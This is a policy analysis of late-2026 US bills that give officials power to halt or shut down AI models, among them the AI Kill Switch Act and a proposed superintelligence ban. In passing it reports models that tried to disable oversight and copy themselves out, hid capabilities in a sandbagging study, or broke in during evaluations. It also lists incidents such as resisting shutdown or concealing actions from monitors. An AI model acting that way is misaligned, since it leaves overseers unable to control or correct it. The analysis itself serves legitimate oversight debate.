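Trahan's revision of late 2026 keeps a power to block dangerous models and still relies on independent verifiers, according to Hashim and colleagues. The clearest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July bill would have preempted state laws on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This might make the emergency power slightly more useful, because a company's report to a state regulator could alert federal officials to a danger they would otherwise have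 missed.

The regulator's role also seems to have grown. In the July bill, verifiers mainly judge a company's safety framework, management and precautions. In the revised version, according to Hashim and colleagues, a new Commerce Department regulator would establish an evaluations regime for advanced AI, which suggests closer attention to the models themselves. They still found it the least prescriptive of the three bills from around the start of December because it sets no binding federal safety standards. They do not give the revised trigger or timetable, so the 45-day and 90-day limits can be attributed only to the July version.

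The revision has also lost its Republican support for now, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Bipartisan support matters more for an emergency power than for most laws, because each party has to expect that the other will sometimes control the Commerce Department.

### Too late, or too easily declared

The best argument for such an order is that it affects one model at a time, unlike a licensing law. A mistaken order against a hosted model would be costly but reversible. The government would also have to give reasons, bear the burden of proof at a hearing and start again every 90 days, none of which it had to do in June 2026. In an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future praised the July bill's "meaningful emergency response authority" and called the bill as a whole targeted and based on risk.

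The advocacy group ARI credited the bill for including a way to halt deployment but objected that developers would still be the first to decide whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it, despite their strong incentive to release. The Secretary could act before a release if a verifier or an employee gave warning in time. Otherwise the order would come after the model was in use, which may be soon enough for a hosted model but is too late for one whose weights have been published.

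Officials also tend to hesitate. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash in October 2018, but it waited until March 2019, three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already acted. Suspending a leading AI model to prevent a catastrophe would interrupt thousands of businesses and could cost its developer billions. If the order worked, no catastrophe would occur, and critics would say that the danger had never been real. A Secretary in that position might well wait for stronger evidence, which might not come until the catastrophe happened.

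An equally serious worry is that a Secretary could declare an emergency too easily. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement from his office, but a company could not tell from the definition of "imminent" when its model was at risk of suspension. A Secretary with a grudge could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment and no court able to review the evidence. The order could last 45 days, which is a long time in this industry and more than three times the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview. The Secretary could then let it lapse without defending it to a judge, and by then some of the developer's customers would have moved to a rival.

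Congress can't resolve both complaints just by making the trigger easier or harder to meet, because either change would address one and worsen the other. Quick review by a judge would help with the second complaint without worsening the first, because the order could stay in force for the week or two the judge needed. Congress could also define the trigger better, using mine-safety law as a model. A federal inspector can order miners out of an area where an "imminent danger" exists, which the law defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it.

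Under that definition, an agency would compare how soon an AI model could cause harm with how soon the developer could prevent it. A jailbreak that the developer could block the same day would not usually justify a suspension, unless attackers were already using it. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen would justify one, even if the first attack was probably a year away, because nobody could take the weights back.

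## Required shutdown capability and orders after an incident

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the companies behind the biggest commercial models to keep the ability to stop them. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use that ability, but only after something has gone wrong, so the bill does not need to define "imminent".

Lieu's office published a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dated 13 July. The version introduced ten days later had the same size thresholds, reporting deadline and fines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

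The draft covers an AI system if the computing power that went into it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. For the rules to apply, the company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would run the program and could change the definitions of covered systems and companies by regulation.

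### What a company would have to be able to do

Engineers call running a trained model "inference". A hosted model does this on thousands of chips, often in several data centres, and a gateway checks each customer's credentials before passing on a request. The draft would require a company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risking a covered incident, or a violation of the law or the system's terms of service;
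- shut the system down.

After users' access ends, the model can still run for the developer's own staff and any agents they have launched. Stopping inference halts those uses too. The draft does not define "shut down". Courts usually assume that Congress does not list the same thing twice, so the term should mean more than stopping inference, perhaps also ending further training. CISA would have to define the term in its rules. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear what the switch would turn off, who would use it and when.

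Suspending particular accounts is often the most useful of the four, because a company that can identify the accounts using a jailbreak can block them and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic could not be this selective in June 2026 because it could not single out its foreign users.

CISA would also have to consider requiring finer controls for when there is credible evidence that an incident might happen. A company could throttle the model by slowing it down, limiting access to it or giving it fewer chips. It could also disable one capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

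Throttling mainly gives defenders more time. If an AI agent needs 20,000 steps to break into a network and takes one a second, it finishes in about five and a half hours. At a tenth of that speed it needs more than two days, and defenders may find it before it finishes. Disabling a capability works well if it comes from a tool the developer can disconnect, such as a web browser, but removing knowledge of chemistry from the model's weights is much harder.

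This part of the draft only requires CISA to "consider" these finer controls, so the agency could comply without requiring any of them. Its binding rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180, so companies might have to build the controls before learning what good ones look like. The draft also doesn't require companies to test their controls. Nuclear plants have to test their reactor shutdown systems regularly, and CISA would be wise to write a similar rule.

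A working shutdown switch stops the model, but any ordinary program the model has left on someone else's server will keep running. The switch also has no effect on stolen copies of the weights or copies the developer has published. Lieu acknowledged this last limit in an interview, saying that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

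### Is the duty necessary?

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion shows how little some participants know about the technology. He told NBC News that models cannot yet take over computers and resist shutdown, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring.

Gates is right that a developer can normally switch off a hosted model, so requiring developers to keep that ability would add little burden. The requirement may also matter more later. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. His statement supporting the bill appears in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*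 (2026).

Gates's point about monitoring is stronger. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the evaluation continue, so a better shutdown switch would not have helped. The draft requires companies to report incidents but not to monitor for them.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed requiring a shutdown capability without giving the government power to order its use. His AI Emergency Button Act would have made developers install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency. The companies would have decided when to use it, the news agency Anadolu reported. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day on the Senate floor, according to Fox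 News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told the network that his Republican colleagues did not want to do anything about AI. Because the Senate never voted, the episode is weak evidence of how a bill that had gone through hearings would do.

Gottheimer and Lawler, the sponsors of the NSA testing bill, have proposed a milder measure, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access, Giella reported.

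### Four covered incidents

Under the 13 July draft, the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of these is enough, if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
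3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The draft's examples of the fourth are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

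Some supporters describe a broader power than the text creates. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". However, the draft would let the government issue an order only after an incident. Credible risk is relevant only to the finer controls that CISA might require companies to build.

Only the second kind of incident involves any damage, so the Secretary could in principle order a shutdown because a model hid one harmless action from a monitor. But a model that would teach any customer to make a pathogen might not qualify for a shutdown if it had concealed nothing and nobody had yet used its instructions. The FRONTIER Act's test would give the opposite result in both cases, because it depends on how much harm a model could do, not on whether it has misbehaved.

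Testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, so without the exclusion for testing, a company would risk a shutdown order whenever they succeeded, and would test less. But the exclusion also rules out much of the best evidence of danger, including the controlled tests that Chaudhry cited.

### From the finding to the court

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow for an emergency. The July FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control. The Secretary could act sooner on information from another source, such as a victim or an employee, but would often have to wait for the company's report.

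The Secretary would have to work through CISA's director and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. Neither could veto the order, and the company would have no right to a hearing beforehand. The order could require any of the four basic actions, or another action, so long as it was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

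The company would then have to preserve the model weights and the system's telemetry (automatic records of what it did), notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, all as soon as practicable. Preserving the weights lets investigators run the model again in isolation to see whether it repeats the behaviour, but it also leaves a working copy that someone could restart or steal.

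CISA would have to check the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. These checks matter most for internal use, which customers can't see. The Secretary would also have to report the order to Congress, but with no deadline.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday, 48 hours later, to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, which would end on Monday 8 March if the company filed at the last moment. If the Secretary does not answer, the law treats the silence as a refusal. The company has until 30 April to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

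Counting silence as a refusal would help the company, because the D.C. Circuit normally won't hear a challenge to an agency's decision while the challenger is still asking the agency to reconsider it. Without this rule, an official could keep the company out of court by never answering. A company in a hurry could also skip the petition and sue on the first day.

The court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case, because the draft does not remove its usual power to do so. On this point the Kill Switch Act is more favorable to developers than the July FRONTIER Act, which would mostly prevent courts from interfering with a provisional order for up to 45 days.

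The Kill Switch Act is much worse for companies after the first few weeks, because its orders don't expire. The Secretary would not have to state what a company must do to end an order, or lift the order once the company had fixed the problem. A company that found a fix in June would have missed both deadlines. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and perhaps sue over a refusal, but the draft gives it no clear right to an answer.

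### Fines

After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the act, and up to $20 million for each day it violated the part on emergency orders. The act sets no prison term, but the Attorney General could ask a judge to order compliance, and defying that order would be contempt of court.

A clause near the end of the draft excuses trivial violations and any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is presumably meant to spare companies from fines over paperwork. But if a shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency because of a software bug, the company could fix the bug three weeks later and argue that it had never violated the act. Congress should limit the clause to defects that a company finds before anyone needs to use the mechanism.

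### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, was a forerunner of the federal bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. It would also have had to write down when it would use this ability.

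SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's computing resources. This could matter if a model took over the developer's own systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its controllers out. A data-centre operator could still disconnect those servers without knowing the passwords. The Kill Switch Act would cover a cloud company only if the company itself offered the model to customers and earned enough from it.

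Under California's SB 1047, the state's attorney general would have had to go to court to get a shutdown, because the bill did not let officials order one themselves.

The bill caused a backlash in Silicon Valley, which *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) described that June. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argued that nobody would develop open-source AI if a competitor could shut down their work. Critics feared that a company such as Meta would have to be able to switch off everything other people had built with a model it published. The early wording allowed that reading, but amendments narrowed the requirement, and the final text would have covered only copies the developer controlled.

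A law can either require developers to be able to stop every copy of a model, which amounts to a ban on publishing the weights, or exempt the copies they don't control. The amendments to SB 1047 met the objection by adding this exemption, which left the problem of stopping those copies unsolved. Lieu's bill included such an exemption from the start.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He did not specifically object to the shutdown duty, but California left it out of SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later.

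### Services that depend on the model

A sudden shutdown could harm people unconnected to the incident. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that the bill would build a point of failure into banking, power grids and water systems, because AI agents are becoming part of all three.

Lieu replied that the government can already cause this kind of disruption. Citing the June letter to Anthropic, Lieu wrote that current law offers no option between "do nothing" and a shutdown felt around the world. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava similarly told TechTarget that lawmakers want a response that depends on the specific harm, from slowing a model down to stopping it.

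The draft supports Lieu only in part. CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes rules about what companies must build, but that could be years before an emergency. Any action the Secretary orders must be proportionate to the incident, but the draft does not mention the harm the action might do. A judge might interpret "proportionate" to cover that harm. SB 1047 was clearer, because it required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act could put the same duty on the Secretary with one added sentence.

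Falling back to an earlier version is the most promising way to limit the damage, but it won't always work. The earlier version may share the flaw, especially if both came from the same initial training run. It may also handle a customer's instructions differently, which could create a new danger for a water company that had never tried it.

Hosted models also fail by accident, so any service that cannot run for a few hours without one is already unsafe. A hospital or power company should have a fallback whether or not Congress passes the bill. This is a good reply to worries about a brief suspension, but a weaker one if an order lasts for months, because few customers can keep a spare system running that long. Time limits like those in the FRONTIER Act would therefore protect customers as well as developers.

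The CyberScoop article also compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit the access mechanism. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because Clipper threatened the secrecy of people's messages, while a kill switch threatens a service's availability. For a hosted model, most of the controls an attacker would want already exist. The bill might add a fast, well-known procedure for using them on the government's instructions, which an attacker could try to trigger with a forged order. CISA could reduce that risk by requiring two people at the company to approve a shutdown and giving them a secure way to confirm that an order is genuine, but the draft does not require it to do either.

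## Pauses and bans written into the statute

In a statutory pause, Congress stops a whole class of work on the day the law takes effect, and the agency decides only whether and when the work may resume. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, every model keeps running until an official finds that something has gone wrong.

During a statutory pause, a company cannot apply for permission to proceed, even with excellent safety evidence. It has to wait until the government has finished its own work, such as hiring staff and writing rules, so government inaction stops the whole industry. Under a licensing law, a developer can apply, and a good application may succeed. If the agency never answers, only that applicant has to wait. A permanent ban is stricter than a pause because only Congress can lift it.

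### From an open letter to a moratorium on data centres

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

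A second statement, in October 2025, replaced the six-month period with two conditions. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support. The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both appeals as grounds for a bill that would halt data center construction.

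Sanders introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, sponsored it with him. It would halt "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. No agency could end the moratorium sooner, and it would continue if Congress did nothing. The word "expressly" has limited force, because the Supreme Court noted in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one repeals its laws.

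A freeze on data centre construction is easy to enforce because sites the size of a small town can't be hidden, but it is a slow and indirect way to halt a frontier model. Existing data centres would keep running, and a developer could train its next model on chips it had been using to serve customers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six months later, Sanders proposed stopping the training itself. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

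The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. If the summary had been law, he would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had violated it.

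Under the 23 September text, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This second test doesn't require general ability, so it might cover a specialised system that could design and release a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

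The ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced lists six of these traits, and that any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for internal use.

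The temporary pause has a simpler test, covering work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, a tenth of the figure in most of the other bills. A cluster of 100,000 chips would perform that many in about three days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the bill would set its threshold close to where the 2023 letter did.

According to Stan's report on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The department, advised by a scientific board, would have to write rules for AI development, including requirements that companies submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public deployment. A company would also need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. This strict licensing system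 would replace the pause, while the ban on superintelligence would continue.

Violators of S. 5493 could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in S. 5616 or the July FRONTIER Act. Reason reports that, unlike those bills, it would also punish recklessness. For companies, the 3 September summary proposes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution.

### Would the bill ban today's models?

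The Reason article argues that the bill would cover current models, and its best evidence is a 23 September press release from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar. They said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a court might read the list more narrowly than the press release describes it. To "automate" AI research could mean doing all of it without people, which is much more than writing code for a human researcher. The words "greatly accelerate" are harder to read narrowly. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in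 research. People who could face 20 years in prison would want Congress to settle in advance whether a doubling counts as "great".

A ban on possession could take away products that customers already have, whereas a pause on development would not. The sponsors have not explained why a bill that temporarily pauses advanced AI would also permanently outlaw some of it.

### Two hard cases

A model that surpassed every expert in mathematics but was mediocre at law, medicine and planning would not be superintelligent under the 23 September definition, because mathematics is one domain and the definition requires most of them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years without generally being considered superintelligent.

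The definition gets harder to apply as the model improves elsewhere. There is no agreed list of domains, and the answer can change with how finely they are divided. If mathematics and office work count as one domain each, the score is one each, but if tasks are counted instead, each field may contain thousands. It is also unclear whether the model has to beat an average person or the best specialist. Judges sometimes resolve such doubts in a criminal law in favour of the defendant, which would favour the specialist standard, so the definition would cover fewer models.

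The mathematics model might still be illegal, because much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming, and a model that found much better training methods could "greatly accelerate" that research. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the pause would already have prohibited it. The definition of superintelligence would rarely matter, because the list of traits and the computing threshold would both rule out a model long before it met that definition.

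Suppose a developer trains a model under an approved plan after the pause ends, and four months later an outside tester discovers that the model can deceive its operators and hide the evidence. The developer probably committed no crime during training, because recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the developer had no sign of one. Once the developer receives the tester's report, though, it knowingly possesses a forbidden system. So does the tester, if it has a copy, and so does anyone who has downloaded the weights and learns of the finding.

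The 3 September summary gives the new department two ways to deal with such a discovery. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removal is technically doubtful, because an ability that seems to be gone may only be dormant, like those hidden in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging study. The summary mentions no grace period. Congress could add one, with a duty to report the discovery and isolate the weights within a few days, so that a developer could come forward without admitting to a crime.

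Without a grace period, a developer might avoid testing its models. The recklessness standard partly addresses this problem, because a company that trained a very large model and refused to test it would arguably be ignoring a serious risk. That is a decent reason to include recklessness, though a prosecutor would have to prove what the company's managers were thinking.

### Supporters and opponents

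Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The endorsers were asking Congress to stop their own employers' main line of work, though so few people can't show what thousands of their colleagues think.

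The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China on AI, declined to join them. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but said "a more measured approach" was needed. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar later proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican support. S. 5493 would be a poor source for the wording because, according to Reason, it uses the term only once and does not define it.

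### The argument for stopping first

The case for a statutory pause goes roughly like this:

1. AI may soon do most AI research, and its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can respond.
2. Nobody knows how to reliably control a system much more capable than people.
3. Companies will not stop on their own while their rivals continue.
4. An order against a finished model could come too late, because a superintelligence might not obey the company that received the order.
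5. So Congress should stop the work before such a system exists, and let development resume only under rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* explains that research might speed up suddenly because training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. A company that had trained one automated researcher could immediately run a great many copies, day and night.

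Whether progress would then keep accelerating is a separate question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats it as a contest between two forces: better AI does more research, but each further improvement may be harder to find. In a simple version of such a model, let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done doubles. If the pace of research rises in step with the quality of the software, each doubling of total research takes

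2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and progress runs away. With *r* at 0.5, each takes about 40% longer, and the boom fades. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about whether *r* is above 1, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow things down even if it is. METR's estimate shows that AI already speeds up AI research, but one doubling of the pace is compatible with either outcome.

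The sponsors base their claim about control on that summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Those incidents show that developers can lose control of their current systems, at least during tests. They are weaker evidence that control is impossible, since better isolation and a quicker response to the June alert would probably have prevented the worst of them. Supporters can fairly reply that companies that make ordinary mistakes with today's models will also make them with stronger ones.

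The evidence about rivalry is better. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and accuses all three of racing ahead anyway. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down. A federal law could give them part of what they asked for by binding every American lab at once.

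The fourth step is the weakest support for this particular bill. If a superintelligence could resist a shutdown, that is a strong reason to ban building one, but a much weaker reason to stop every training run above 10^25 operations, most of which would not produce a superintelligence. Supporters must also argue that nobody can tell in advance which run will produce the dangerous model, so the threshold has to be well below the danger. The surprises of 2026 make that plausible, but a threshold that low would also stop a lot of harmless work.

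### When would the pause end?

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, but the Sanders-Casar bill sets no period. The length of its pause depends on when the department is "fully staffed", as Stan put it, and few government departments ever are. Congress would have to provide the money and the Senate would have to confirm a secretary. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Senate Republicans who wanted to weaken it held up confirmation of a director until July 2013.

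A pause would reverse the politics of such delays. People who dislike a regulator usually try to cut its money and staff, but doing that to this one would keep the AI companies shut. The industry and its allies would have to help build the department quickly, while a senator who wanted the pause to last could block its nominees. Supporters may consider this the design's best feature, though opponents can reply that it gives a few senators a veto over an entire industry.

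A developer could ask a court to order the department to write overdue rules, but the court couldn't hire the staff needed to write them. Congress could instead have the pause expire on a set date unless renewed, but that would bring back the usual incentive to stall.

The opposite worry is that the department could hire all its staff and publish clear rules even if nobody has learned how to control a superintelligence. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but work on systems just short of superintelligence could resume. The 2025 statement had called for scientific consensus, which is a better measure of safety but might never be reached.

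### Other countries

An American law can't stop a lab in China. Casar acknowledged that some in the tech industry oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it doesn't address foreign ones.

The bill would have some effect abroad. Its ban on funding could stop American investors from paying for a forbidden system in another country, and the 3 September summary calls for export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. The new department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements. Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

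*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out what such a treaty might contain. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and prohibited research leading towards superintelligence. Because neither side would trust the other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify what their owners used them for. Tracking chips is a fairly promising way to police large training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Research is harder to police, because a small team can work on a better training method without a large cluster.

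Reagan's example supports negotiating more than pausing first. The treaty he signed in 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles on the same schedule, under inspection. The Sanders-Casar bill would stop American developers immediately, whether or not China had agreed to pause. The bill could instead make the pause take effect only when China accepts a matching one. That would answer the objection about foreign labs, but it would also let the Chinese government decide when an American safety law takes effect.

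## Which models and events set the power off

A bill's coverage threshold determines which models and companies it applies to, and its trigger determines when an official may act. The official cannot halt a dangerous model if the threshold excludes it or the trigger has not been met.

| Bill and version | Coverage threshold | Trigger | Activities the power can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, as introduced in December 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Finding, after a review, that the developer has not done enough about weapons or cyber risks | Deployment |
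| S. 2938, as introduced in September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's failure to take part in testing or supply materials | Deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act, draft of 13 July 2026 | Computing power worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | Finding that a covered incident has occurred | Running the model and giving access to it; perhaps further training |
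| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Training, deployment and internal use |
| S. 5493 (pause), as introduced in September 2026 | 10^25 operations or more | Enactment | Development |
| S. 5493 (ban), as introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligence, or any of six listed traits | Enactment | Development, possession, funding and deployment, including internal use |

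The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act came later than these texts, around the start of December 2026, but their sponsors can choose from the same kinds of test.

### Tests of size

A developer can work out how much computing power a training run will take before starting it, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test. But the threshold measures only what goes into training, so it can miss a capable model trained with a more efficient method, and it doesn't account for how people use a model afterwards. OpenAI launched roughly 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but the training compute would have been the same if it had launched only one.

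A bill must also specify which operations count. The July House text of FRONTIER includes later training, but it does not clearly count the operations a larger model performs to write training material for a smaller one. A company could spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model, use its answers to train a second model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and sell only the second. The model on sale would probably be below the threshold, even though the large one was above it. But if the Commerce Secretary had already suspended the large model, the order would normally cover the second as well, because the clause on derived models applies to "any model" and sets no minimum size.

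The draft Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives sets its threshold in dollars, based on the prevailing price of cloud computing. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At $2 an hour, that work costs about $140 million and the draft covers the model, but at $1 an hour it costs about $70 million and the draft doesn't. Cheaper chips therefore raise the amount of computation a model needs to be covered, while better methods let developers do more with less. The draft also doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or at the time of the order, so a model might drop out of coverage while customers were still using it.

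The draft's test is based on the computing power that went into a system "developed" at that cost. The word "developed" may help the government because it is broader than "trained" and could include failed runs and experiments.

A revenue test spares small companies that could not afford to comply, but it works badly for new models. The draft requires $500 million in revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, a model released in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, so the draft could not cover it until January 2028, and its developer might have replaced it by then. CISA could fix this when it updates the draft's definitions, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

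### Tests of danger

A capability test works as well on an efficiently trained model as on an expensive one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers use such tests in their safety policies. These developers specify in advance an ability that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use a biological weapon.

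A test for dangerous capabilities needs a model to run on, so it can't justify blocking a training run before it starts, and it covers only the dangers that someone thought to list. Such tests are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

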